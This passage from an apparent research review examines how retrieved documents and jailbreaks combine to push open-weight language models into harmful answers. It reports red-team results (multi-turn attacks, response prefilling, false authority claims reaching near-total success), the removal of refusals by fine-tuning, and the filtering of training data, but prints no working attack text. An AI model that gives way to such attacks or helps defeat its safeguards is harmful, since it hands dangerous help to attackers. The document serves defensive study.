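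This error comes from assuming that harm rises steadily as pages move from opposing the request to fully answering it. Harm is 0.48 points higher with pages that merely discuss the subject than with pages that oppose the request, then stays almost level until the page gives a complete answer. More accurately, nearly any relevant text has most of the effect, open opposition reduces it, and a complete answer adds a little more.

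The figure of 0.23 also understates the importance of relevance, because it compares an opposing page with no page. Opposing pages on an unrelated topic scored only 1.70, so changing the topic while keeping the stance made a difference of 0.55 points. The effects of relevance and commitment also don't simply add together, because the commitment effect fell from 0.22 with relevant pages to 0.12 with off-topic ones.

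The comparisons to the harm level without a page contain an unexplained inconsistency. For all four Qwen models, the confidence intervals in the appendix lie entirely below the differences between the averages in the main tables. If the intervals are right, opposing pages raised harm by about 0.26 points on average instead of 0.45 (taking the middle of each model's interval), and α would be close to zero. The comparison between relevant and off-topic pages does not use the level without a page, so the finding that topic matters is more reliable than the exact value of α.

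### Where the harmful content comes from

If a page contains only warnings and a model gives harmful help after reading it, the harmful content must have come from elsewhere. Nawal and colleagues looked for its source in two Qwen models, using 100 requests for each. Opposing pages made the response more harmful in 26 cases for the smaller model and 28 for the larger. The judge scored the pages themselves, as though they were responses, at 2.35 and 1.93 on average, while the models' responses scored 4.15 and 4.29.

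The researchers then compared these responses with what the same models wrote with their refusals disabled and no page to read. Most responses were closer in wording to this output than to the page (79% for the smaller model and 91% for the larger), though there were only 14 and 11 cases. A comparison across all 100 requests supports the same conclusion. With an opposing page, the larger model's mean score was 4.15 when it could produce harmful content from its own knowledge and 2.25 when it could not. A model might be more compliant on subjects it knows well, even without a page. After the researchers allowed for this, the link between knowledge and score remained significant for the larger model but not for the smaller one.

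They also rewrote the opposing pages, replacing words about the harmful subject with neutral ones while keeping the warnings and the structure. The probability of a refusal-like opening recovered from 18% to 65% in the smaller model and from 30% to 81% in the larger one. The topic's vocabulary therefore causes much of the drop in refusal-like openings, and the warnings do not prevent it.

This is the most direct evidence for the topic explanation, though its numbers are not entirely clear. The rewriting test reportedly used 50 cases per model in which opposing pages had increased harm, but the pool they came from contained only 26 and 28 such cases. The test also covers only Qwen, the family that was unusually sensitive to the topic in the Wikipedia benchmark.

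### Separating the fetch from the question

To test the effect of commitment, Nawal and colleagues had the user first ask the model only to fetch the page, then make the harmful request in the next turn. The model has the same text as before, but it did not fetch it to carry out the harmful request. This change lowered harm in seven of the eight models and reduced mean harm from 2.66 to 2.44.

Commitment cannot be the main cause, because the same text also raised harm when the researchers pasted it into the prompt and the model fetched nothing. Pasting it raised the mean harm score to 2.47, which accounts for 0.67 points of the total rise of 0.86.

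To check whether an extra turn helped merely by giving the model another chance to refuse, the researchers put a harmless exchange before the usual combined request. In the six models they tested, this lowered harm by 0.10 points, while separating the fetch from the request lowered it by 0.29. Adding harmless questions between the two made only a small further difference.

These controls don't rule out the order of the text as an explanation. In the combined version, the page comes between the harmful request and the answer. In the separated and pasted versions, which have almost the same mean, the request comes right before the answer. Models may refuse more readily when they have just read the request, whether or not they fetched anything for it. A version that repeats the request after the fetched page would help to distinguish the effect of order from that of commitment.

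Whichever explanation is right, fetching first has a practical advantage. Seven models answered 85.0% of harmless trivia questions correctly when the fetch came first and 68.5% when it was combined with the question. But fetching first only works if somebody has already chosen the page, because an agent that writes its own search query has to see the request before writing it.

### Weaker effects in closed models

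Nawal and colleagues repeated parts of the study with six models that they describe as closed, although the weights of DeepSeek-V3 are public. Opposing pages raised the mean for all six, by 0.07 to 0.61 points. GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet were the least affected. Their means started between 1.00 and 1.37 because they refused nearly everything.

These results leave out copyright requests, for which opposing pages lowered harm by 1.75 to 3.38 points in four of the six models. The researchers explain that such pages tend to discuss enforcement rather than the song or book the user wants, so they are not really on topic. That is plausible, but leaving out these requests favours the paradox, and the averages for the open-weight models include them.

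The commitment effect was 0.31 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.26 in Claude Sonnet, similar to the open-weight average. It was between 0.04 and 0.08 in Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4 and o4-mini. In DeepSeek-V3 the effect reversed, and separating the fetch from the request made the model 0.37 points more harmful. Operators would need to test the separation on the model they use before relying on it.

### Why the two studies disagree about on-topic text

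Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that text on the topic that didn't contain the answer clearly increased judged harm in only one of five models. Nawal and colleagues found an increase in most of their eight models, even with web pages that opposed the request. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Four of Nawal and colleagues' models belong to the Qwen family, and opposing pages raised harm by an average of 0.70 points in these, compared with 0.20 in the other four.

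Three models appear in both studies, which allows a closer comparison. The pages most like the on-topic Wikipedia articles are those that discuss the subject without providing what the user asks for. They raised the mean by 1.65 points in Qwen2.5-7B but only by about 0.4 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Both studies therefore find Qwen by far the most sensitive of the three. (The Llama figure is doubtful, because 47% of that model's outputs in the web-page study were tool calls instead of ordinary answers.)

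The instructions probably explain some of the remaining difference. Indira Saravanan and Fraser told the models to answer only from the documents, which gave the models a reason to decline unrelated to safety. Nawal and colleagues asked for a response based on the page but did not forbid the models from adding to it. The instructions cannot be the whole explanation, since An and colleagues found almost the same rate of unsafe answers whether or not they allowed models to use their own knowledge.

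The two studies also used different tasks. The Wikipedia benchmark asks only for information and excludes requests to write harmful material, so a model without the facts can give little help. The web-page study includes requests for threats and disinformation, which a model can write without a source. Its five-point scale also captures partial help that the guard classifiers in the Wikipedia study may have labelled safe.

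The pages may also differ in content. The Wikipedia benchmark used only on-topic sets that a judge had found not to answer the question. In the web-page study, the human annotators' disagreements with the automatic stance ratings often concerned pages that were defensive in tone but contained operational detail. Some pages rated as mere discussion may therefore have contained part of the answer.

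The topic explanation still holds, but how much topic matters depends on the model. The evidence for it is strong in Qwen and weaker in Llama and Gemma. An answer in the text is the more consistent cause, because it increased harm in every model that Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested. Removing such answers from a corpus is therefore worthwhile for any open-weight model, but an operator who runs a model as sensitive as Qwen2.5-7B should expect the remaining text to still cause unsafe responses.

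## What a jailbreak and retrieved text do together

A harmful answer is useful to someone only if the model complies with the request and the information it gives is good enough. A jailbreak affects whether the model complies. Retrieved text can affect this too, as the experiments with Wikipedia and web pages showed, and it can also supply knowledge the model lacks.

The probability of a useful harmful answer is therefore a product:

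H = W × K

W is the probability that the model tries to give the harmful help, and K is the probability that the help is accurate when it tries. Their product, H, is the probability that a request gets accurate harmful help. If a model tries half the time and is right in a fifth of those attempts, H is 0.5 × 0.2, or one request in ten. Raising either W or K achieves little if the other is near zero, as when a model has an excellent source but always refuses.

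Results from Indira Saravanan and Fraser show roughly how far documents can raise K. Their five models answered 4% to 10% of harmless questions correctly from memory, but 82% to 92% when the documents contained the answer. Models should rarely refuse harmless questions, so nearly all of this difference comes from knowledge.

Willingness (W) is harder to measure, because a model may refuse only because it lacks the answer. When asked about a way of causing fatal car accidents described in a certain book, Phi-4 refused on grounds of harm when it had no documents. When it was given random articles on subjects such as gardening, it replied that they did not mention the book. A tester can rule out a lack of information as the reason for a refusal by supplying the answer.

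A model that does not refuse a request has not necessarily helped with it. In many cases the model acknowledged that the request was harmful and then gave only safe advice, such as how to protect a network from interception.

### Optimised prompts that failed once documents were present

An and colleagues combined retrieved documents with one class of jailbreak, optimised suffixes. The attacker in their test had the weights and could use the retriever, but could not alter the corpus. They searched for suffixes on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B v0.3 using two methods, one that produces nonsense and one that produces readable text. For each model, they drew 50 harmful questions at random from those it had refused both with and without documents, and ran each search five times per question.

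Jailbreak suffixes found without documents in the input often succeeded on Llama under the same condition. Most failed when the input included retrieved paragraphs, regardless of how many. Readable suffixes did slightly better than nonsensical ones, and the success rate dropped less on Mistral, the less safe of the two models.

The notation for RAG helps to explain the failure. The search looks for a suffix s that makes an agreeable opening, a, as probable as possible after the plain question:

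π(a | i′ ⊕ q ⊕ s)

With retrieval, the probability that matters is

π(a | i ⊕ D ⊕ q ⊕ s)

The instruction has changed from i′ to i, and the paragraphs D now come before the question. The model's computation at each token depends on all the text before it, so a suffix fitted to one input may not work in another. Arditi and colleagues found that a suffix can work by shifting the attention of certain heads away from the harmful request. The paragraphs may disrupt that effect, but this is a guess, because An and colleagues did not examine the models' internals.

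They then repeated the search with documents in the input, using five paragraphs retrieved for the original question and keeping them fixed. The new suffixes often succeeded with these paragraphs. In use, however, the retriever receives the question and the suffix together, and the extra words change which paragraphs it ranks highest. The model then reads D(q ⊕ s) instead of D(q), and the success rate fell, though it stayed higher than for suffixes found without documents.

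These results are good evidence that optimised suffixes are fragile, but weak evidence about other jailbreaks. An and colleagues did not test role-play stories or persuasive arguments, and people don't fit those token by token to one exact input. The comparison also favours the setting where the search took place, because the program kept each suffix on the basis that it worked there.

Retrieved documents might even help some jailbreaks succeed. The survey *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) argues that these documents can make an unsafe response seem justified, and that a model may treat them as trusted. That seems plausible for a jailbreak that relies on persuasion, but the argument isn't based on measurements of the two together.

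### Why the effects cannot simply be added

Suppose that a jailbreak alone gets a model to comply with 70% of harmful requests and documents alone get it to comply with 40%. These rates add up to 110%, so either method alone must work on at least 10% of the requests. An and colleagues found a similar overlap without jailbreaks, since many of the questions that the model answered unsafely on its own also got unsafe answers with documents.

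If retrieved documents stop a jailbreak from working, the combined figure can be lower still, and may fall below that for the jailbreak alone, as happened with the optimised suffixes.

A jailbreak and a retrieved document can together increase the number of useful harmful answers by more than the sum of their separate effects, because that number depends on the product of the model's willingness to answer and its knowledge (W × K). The jailbreak may make the model willing to answer a question it knows little about, while the document provides facts that the model would have refused to pass on without the jailbreak.

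Jailbreaks and retrieved documents can each affect both W and K. A jailbreak that disguises the request can lower K by leaving the model unable to interpret the request, and a document on the topic can change W. Which effect dominates depends on the jailbreak, the document and the model.

*Highlight & Summarize* (Cherubin and Paverd, 2025) describes a RAG system in which the model that writes the answer never receives the user's question. Another component reads the question and picks out relevant passages, and the writing model summarises only those. A jailbreak in the question cannot reach the writing model directly, so it should have much less effect on whether that model refuses. The writing model still receives the passages, which could contain something harmful. On certain question-answering tasks, judges rated the answers at least as good as those of a standard RAG system.

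### The experiment that would measure the combination

The standard test of whether two causes strengthen or weaken each other is to try all four combinations. Here, the same model would get the same harmful requests with neither a jailbreak nor retrieved documents, with each alone, and with both. The table gives invented results for 200 requests. "Attempted" is the share of requests for which the model tried to give the harmful help, and "accurate" is the share of all requests for which it gave correct harmful help.

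| Invented results | No documents | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 5% attempted, 1% accurate | 15% attempted, 10% accurate |
| Jailbreak | 60% attempted, 18% accurate | 50% attempted, 40% accurate |

The interaction is the jailbreak's effect with documents minus its effect without them:

I = (p_both − p_documents) − (p_jailbreak − p_neither)

The interaction between the jailbreak and the retrieved documents would be zero if their effects added. For attempts, it is (50 − 15) − (60 − 5) = −20 percentage points, so the documents weakened the jailbreak's effect. For accurate answers, it is (40 − 10) − (18 − 1) = +13 points, so the combination produced accurate harmful answers more often than the separate effects would predict.

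Both results come from the same 200 requests. With documents, the jailbroken model complied with 50% of requests instead of 60%, but 80% of its answers were correct instead of 30%. A researcher who recorded only compliance might conclude that retrieval had made the model safer, even though the number of useful answers had more than doubled.

Whether the documents seem to strengthen or weaken the jailbreak also depends on how the rates are compared. In the table, the jailbreak multiplies the share of accurate answers by 18 without documents and by only 4 with them, but it adds more percentage points when documents are present. A paper that reports only one of these comparisons can mislead readers, so it is safest to report all four rates.

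A fair test would need jailbreaks from several classes, prepared in advance and not tuned to either condition. It would keep the instructions as similar as possible and hold the documents fixed, so that the jailbreak's wording could not change which documents the model receives. It would also include unrelated documents of the same length and documents on the topic that lack the answer, because these two kinds affect models differently.

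The test would need a fair number of requests. If the four rates came from separate groups of n requests, the standard error of the interaction would be

SE = √( Σ p(1 − p) / n )

where the sum runs over the four rates. For the accurate answers in the table, this is about 4.9 points with 200 requests per group, for a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. The interaction of 13 points would just be distinguishable from zero. With 50 requests the margin would be 19 points, and it would not be. Using the same requests in every condition usually narrows the margin somewhat.

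A limited literature search found no full version of this experiment, though one may exist. An and colleagues come closest, but they chose questions that the model refused both with and without documents when no jailbreak was used. This choice set two of the four cells to zero and excluded questions that the model would answer with documents alone. Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured accuracy, harm and refusal separately, as such an experiment requires, but did not test any jailbreaks.

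### Taking the knowledge out

Refusal training lowers a model's willingness to answer harmful requests (W) but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Filtering the training data aims to reduce the harmful knowledge itself (K), so that a jailbroken model has less of it to draw on.

The most thorough public test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The aim was to minimise the models' knowledge of subjects relevant to biological threats while preserving their other abilities. The training data contained hundreds of millions of documents, too many to filter by hand, so the researchers used two automated stages. The first let through any document with fewer than two terms from a blocklist, which covered over 90% of the data. In the second, a small classifier, trained partly on examples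 labelled by experts, separated the remaining documents into those about the unwanted subjects and those merely about biology. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The strictest version removed everything the blocklist caught, without using the classifier. This was about 8% of the documents in the main training stage and 9% in the final one. Another version used the classifier in the final stage to keep harmless documents the blocklist had caught, which reduced the share removed there to 5%. Both filters probably removed a good deal of useful science, since the researchers preferred deleting too much to deleting too little.

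O'Brien and colleagues measured the knowledge left in the filtered models with a public set of multiple-choice questions. The questions are harmless in themselves but stand in for knowledge that would matter in a biological threat. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of them right, when guessing among four options should get 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a format in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format. Their results on general knowledge and common sense did not noticeably suffer.

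Someone with a model's weights can try to restore the missing knowledge by training the model on relevant papers. More surprisingly, the filtered models substantially resisted this for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, typically fail within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

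O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 training steps a large number. Someone who can run a hundred steps could probably run many thousands at little extra cost. They think good training data may be the real obstacle. The research datasets and tests they used reportedly cost more than $200,000 to build, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble than these fairly harmless stand-ins. But they say nobody knows how the effort put into such data relates to its effect on a model.

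### What filtering cannot do

Filtering training data does not stop a model from using information supplied through retrieval. O'Brien and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to help write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. They tested the models with and without the abstracts. Filtered models lacked the facts but could still use the text they were given, so they did well when they had the abstract.

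Circuit breaking largely prevented this. A model with both safeguards resisted answering even when given the abstract, and the two together also withstood several other attacks better than either did alone. But none of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied text.

These models had no instruction tuning and therefore no ordinary refusal training, so the experiment isolates K. It shows that filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous text, but it does not measure how often a filtered chat model that is also trained to refuse would do so. That rate would depend on W, and documents can change W.

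Homeland Security News Wire's *Filtered Data Stops Openly Available AI Models from Performing Dangerous Tasks* does not mention this gap. It quotes Casper as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". That claim fits the results on further training but is too broad for a model connected to a search tool.

Filtering also has little effect on W. In two studies that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, other researchers filtered toxic and generally harmful text out of the training data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with certain prompts than unfiltered ones. A model may need some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this applies to tendencies, such as rudeness or a readiness to comply, which don't depend on exact information. Precise scientific facts, however, come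 from a small share of the training documents, so removing those documents can remove the facts. The distinction is sensible and fits the evidence so far, though they present it as a hypothesis.

A company that hosts its own model could train it without the dangerous material and keep that material in a separate database that only trusted researchers could connect to. Nobody can enforce this arrangement with an open-weight model, because each user decides what the model reads.

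### Filtering in a released model: Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI applied filtering to a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express reports that the company tried to keep the model's general coding skills while removing cyber-related data from its training corpus and its reinforcement-learning environments, where the model practises tasks and is rewarded for successful attempts. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability. It published the weights in early November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

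The filtered model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws in a controlled environment, and a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5%. The filtered model failed twice as often but still solved about four problems in five. Outsiders have not verified either score.

kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives scores on the same test of 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. K3.1 Pro gained 47.7 points over K3 with filtering and would have gained 57.2 without it, so filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement. K3.1 Pro scored below DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which fits Moonshot's aim, but it is still much more capable than K3.

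Filtering achieved less here than in the biology experiment, possibly for several reasons. O'Brien and colleagues started from scratch, whereas Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* adds that the company removed the material from mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, so the new model may have retained what K3 had already learned about security. The tests also differ. Multiple-choice biology questions test particular facts, while finding a flaw in a program depends on a general ability to read and write code, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

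I found no independent assessment of K3.1 Pro. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American government institutes that test AI models, covers its predecessor, Kimi K3. Until K3.1 Pro has a similar assessment, the comparison is best treated as a developer's claim about its own product, although an invented result would probably have shown a larger drop.

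### A worst-case test with browsing

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at the company studied how dangerous the larger one could become if a skilled team of attackers with a computing budget in the millions of dollars modified it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), they trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to zero, and then trained it further on biology or cybersecurity tasks with access to a web browser. They removed refusals through training rather than a jailbreak, but the study still shows what happens when W is close to 1 and the model can also look things up.

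Biology scores rose a good deal. The released model scored zero on one set of long written questions about biological threats because it refused them all. The altered version scored above the approximate expert baseline of only about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains to the missing refusals and the browser, but they do not separate the two in a way that would fill the four cells described above.

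In cybersecurity, neither change helped much. The original model had never refused the test problems, so there were no refusals to remove. The altered model did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most failures came from poor use of time and tools, such as giving up early on a promising approach. Besides compliance and knowledge, a long task evidently requires the ability to carry the work through.

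Overall, the altered model performed worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. On most biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level of unaltered gpt-oss. OpenAI took these results as support for releasing gpt-oss.

The study also reports that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable model, even though OpenAI had roughly halved the data from several biology sources in gpt-oss's pretraining and had not done so for o4-mini. This tempers the case for filtering but does not contradict O'Brien and colleagues, because halving the data is much milder than trying to remove a subject altogether. It does suggest that a developer's claim to have "filtered" harmful data means little without details of how much it removed and what the model still knows.

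The comparison with o3 is out of date. According to kv.by, K3.1 Pro came within three points of the leading closed model on a broad index of ability, while the gap for open-weight models had previously been twelve points. The finding that gpt-oss added little to the risks of 2025 therefore may not apply to the open-weight models of late 2026.

### Would an ordinary search do as well?

One objection to worrying about retrieved text is that anyone who can retrieve it already has it. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a model can find harmful information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool without the model. Indira Saravanan and Fraser similarly defend releasing their benchmark, arguing that Wikipedia already publishes everything in it.

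The objection is strongest when the document contains the whole answer and the user chose it. A model that accurately repeats a paragraph from a Wikipedia article gives the user no information beyond what is in the article. Many of the most striking figures on retrieval and accuracy come from this situation, so they are better evidence of how poorly refusals hold up than of how much danger the model adds.

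It is weaker when the text and the answer come from different places. As the Wikipedia and web-page experiments found, some models give harmful answers that the documents do not contain. In those cases, having the document is not the same as having the answer. (The user might still find the answer elsewhere, since models learn much of what they know from public text.)

A model may also add something to retrieved text that already contains the facts. It can select the relevant parts of many papers, combine sources that disagree, or work out why a procedure failed. A novice may not know which search to run or which result to trust. On this view, the model matters because it reduces the expertise its user needs, which a list of retrieved pages does not do.

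The gpt-oss study offers some evidence on this reply. It includes a test with questions about what went wrong when somebody made a mistake in a laboratory procedure. The procedures are ones that biologists with doctorates had used themselves, and they are not available online, so a search engine cannot simply return the answers. Both the original and the altered gpt-oss clearly beat the other open-weight models on this test. But at debugging procedures in general, even the altered model fell short of human experts, despite extra training in that skill. In 2025, then, the model was strongest at producing written answers and weaker at the practical help that would most distinguish it from a search engine.

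### What an uplift study measures

Researchers call the difference that a model makes to what a person can achieve its uplift. In a simple form,

U = P(success | model and ordinary search) − P(success | ordinary search alone)

Success has to mean completing a task, and both groups should have similar skills. OpenAI's "High" level for biology uses the same idea. A model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could do without the model.

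When a study tests a jailbreak combined with retrieved text, the comparison group should have the same documents. If 30% of people succeed with the documents alone and 32% succeed when they also have the jailbroken model (invented figures), the uplift is two percentage points, even if the model answered every request. Uplift could also be large despite a modest attack success rate, if the few answers the model gave solved the step on which people usually fail.

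The gpt-oss study did not measure this difference. Its tests scored models, not people using them, and Wallace and colleagues describe most of the tests as harmless stand-ins for steps where people tend to get stuck. The tests allow useful comparisons with experts and other models, but it is still unknown how far a good written answer is from a successful experiment. Research on retrieval is even further from measuring the difference, because it usually checks only whether a response is unsafe or matches a reference answer.

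Comparing a new open-weight model only with those already available can also hide a slow rise in risk. Each developer may find that its model adds little, but Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of such releases could reach a high level of danger without any single one making a clear jump. They advise developers to consider a model's absolute capability as well as what it adds to existing models.

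## How current open-weight models score, and what the scores mean

Most published tests of open-weight models report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a judge scores as answered, and few measure uplift. The ASR depends on how many attempts testers allow per request, how much help they count as an answer and which judge they use, so two careful tests of the same model can produce very different rates.

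### One model, many success rates

Suppose a tester sends a model 100 harmful requests, once each, under the same attack. The model refuses 70, gives vague or partial help with 18, and detailed help with 12. The attack success rate is 30% if any help counts, and 12% if only detailed help does.

Now suppose that the tester allows ten attempts per request and counts a request as answered if any of them works. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the rate after k attempts is

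ASRₖ = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

This gives about 72% for detailed help (1 − 0.88¹⁰) and about 97% for any help (1 − 0.70¹⁰), so the same model could appear in a table at 12% or at 97%.

Real requests differ in how firmly a model refuses them. If half of them never succeed and the other half succeed 24% of the time, the rate on the first attempt is still 12%, but after ten attempts it is only 47%. Converting a one-attempt rate into a ten-attempt rate therefore requires the results for each request.

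The judge also makes mistakes. A judge that catches 9 of the 12 detailed answers and wrongly flags 5% of the other 88 responses would produce a measured rate of 13.4%. This is close to the true 12% only because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel, and a third of the flagged responses would be false alarms. A judge that flags more readily, catching all 12 but wrongly flagging 10% of the rest, would produce a rate of 20.8%. False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. With a false-alarm rate of 5% per response, a model that refuses every time would appear to fail on 40% of requests after ten attempts.

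MLCommons, an industry consortium, warns of "substantial uncertainty" in its safety test, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, because of errors by the judge, the choice of prompts and variation in a model's responses to the same prompt. The test also uses only single, artificial prompts.

Some testers grade responses instead of using a single threshold. Scale AI's *Fortress* has more than 1,010 adversarial prompts written by experts, each with its own marking criteria. A panel of language models applies these criteria to the responses. The resulting average risk score uses more information than a count of successes, but a few very dangerous answers may produce the same average as many mildly bad ones.

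### Where judges disagree

As Indira Saravanan and Fraser expected, their three guard classifiers often disagreed. Each defines harm differently. Meta's Llama Guard 3 uses a list of hazards from MLCommons. Google's ShieldGemma has four policies, covering dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted a response as unsafe if the probability that it violated any one policy exceeded 0.5. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, checks for privacy violations, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses.

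Of the 346 test questions, 96 concern non-violent crimes such as fraud, which none of ShieldGemma's policies specifically covers. If ShieldGemma does not flag an answer to one of these questions, the answer counts as unsafe only if both other classifiers flag it. The result of a majority vote also depends on how often the classifiers flag the same responses. If three classifiers flag 10%, 20% and 30% of the responses, the share flagged by at least two can be anywhere from 0% to 30%.

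The researchers measured agreement between pairs of judges with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of responses on which two judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one flags a response. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly all responses are safe. Two judges that each flag 9% of responses at random would still agree on 84% of them. An and colleagues' two judges agreed 85% of the time, which could be strong agreement or little better than chance, depending on how many responses each judge flagged.

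In the same benchmark, people and a language model agreed far better about accuracy than about harm. Claude Opus 4.7 judged accuracy, with kappas of 0.90 and 0.92 against the two people who checked its labels. Accuracy may be easier to judge than harm because a reference answer settles most cases. But Claude Opus 4.7 is also a much stronger model than the three classifiers, so the weaker agreement on harm may not be due only to the difficulty of defining it.

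### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

A judge that reliably detects harmful answers may not be able to assess whether they are correct. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reports that Mindgard, an AI security testing company, jailbroke two of Moonshot's Kimi models and got them to discuss biological weapons. Mindgard did not establish whether the information would work. Hagendorff and colleagues likewise did not establish whether the answers their judges scored highest would work.

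A jailbroken answer can be poor because the model never had the knowledge, or because the attack made the model worse at the task. One way to measure the second effect is to apply the jailbreak to harmless questions with known answers and calculate

R = accuracy with the jailbreak / accuracy without it

A model that correctly answers 80% of such questions normally and 60% under the jailbreak has an R of 0.75. Its attack success rate would overstate what the attacker gets, even if the judge made no errors.

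The best recent evidence suggests that some jailbreaks barely reduce a capable model's abilities. In May 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), which describes the work, states that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding. It gives no figures for this, and ability on ordinary tasks does not prove that the dangerous answers were correct. Still, the report is evidence against the idea that jailbroken answers are mostly nonsense.

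The three attacks in that test left the request readable, which may be why the model performed so well. Disguised requests probably reduce the quality of the answer more.

### Eight open models, one message or a whole conversation

The largest recent comparison of open-weight models is *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), from the networking company Cisco. It tested eight models with an automated system that uses one model as the attacker and another as the judge. Each target received 1,024 single prompts. In a separate test, the attacking model continued each attack over several turns of conversation.

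| Model | Success with single prompts | Success over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |
| Average | 13.1% | 64.2% |

The paper describes attacks over a conversation as 2 to 10 times as successful as single prompts, but its own figures range from 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4. A buyer who saw only the single-prompt results would rank Qwen as safer than Gemma, but Qwen failed more than three times as often over a conversation.

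A conversation gives an attacker several chances, which might account for part of the increase. If each try independently had a 13.1% chance of success, about seven tries would give a 64% chance of at least one success. But by the same calculation, Gemma's increase would take only two tries and Qwen's almost fifteen. Unless Qwen's conversations were far longer, the number of chances does not explain why the models differ so much, and some models must have become more likely to comply as the conversation went on.

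All five multi-turn techniques succeeded against Mistral between 89% and 95% of the time, so the choice of technique hardly mattered. The most successful technique against Phi-4, GPT-OSS and Gemma was reframing the request after a refusal, which worked 61%, 43% and 33% of the time, respectively.

These rates cover more than harmful compliance. Chang and colleagues tested 102 kinds of threat, and they count revealing a confidential system prompt as a failure. They warn that the judge may have produced false positives and false negatives, and that repeating the test might give different results.

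### Newer models that refuse when asked directly

DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request in FAR.AI's test, which covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. Under attack, it gave harmful help 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. Of the three attacks Struppek and colleagues used, a public jailbreak based on false framing succeeded on every request. The other two, falsely claiming authority and controlling the opening of the response, each succeeded on 99.6%. The public jailbreak dated from an earlier DeepSeek model, worked without any change and took about 15 minutes of an attacker's time.

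The same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, looks fairly robust in a test by the cloud vendor Ubicloud, which gives it 93.5 out of 100 for resistance to jailbreaks, where higher is safer. The test uses the gradient search of Zou and colleagues and the attacking-model loop of Chao and colleagues. Both attacks date from 2023, so developers have had three years to prepare for them, and gradient search already failed completely on Llama-3.1-8B in Mia and colleagues' tests. FAR.AI's result better indicates what someone who reads public forums can do.

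Scores also depend on which requests are tested. Ubicloud gives DeepSeek only 84.4 for refusing harmful requests in general, whereas FAR.AI found no failures on direct requests. FAR.AI asked about severe threats, which safety training is most likely to cover.

The pattern was much the same in Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model from which Moonshot had filtered cyber-related data. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, report that it complied with 0.3% of direct requests. When they began its answer with the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4%. The attack worked in every domain they tested, including cyberattacks. The test measured the model's willingness to help, not its knowledge, so the result does not mean the filtering failed.

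FAR.AI's 99.4% and Cisco's average of 13.1% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that open models have become much worse. FAR.AI's figure is the highest that one effective attack achieved, while Cisco's is an average over many single prompts, including ones that hardly ever work. The maximum describes the danger better because an attacker will use the best available method. An average is more useful for comparing models, if every model is tested on the same prompts.

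### Two trackers from December 2026

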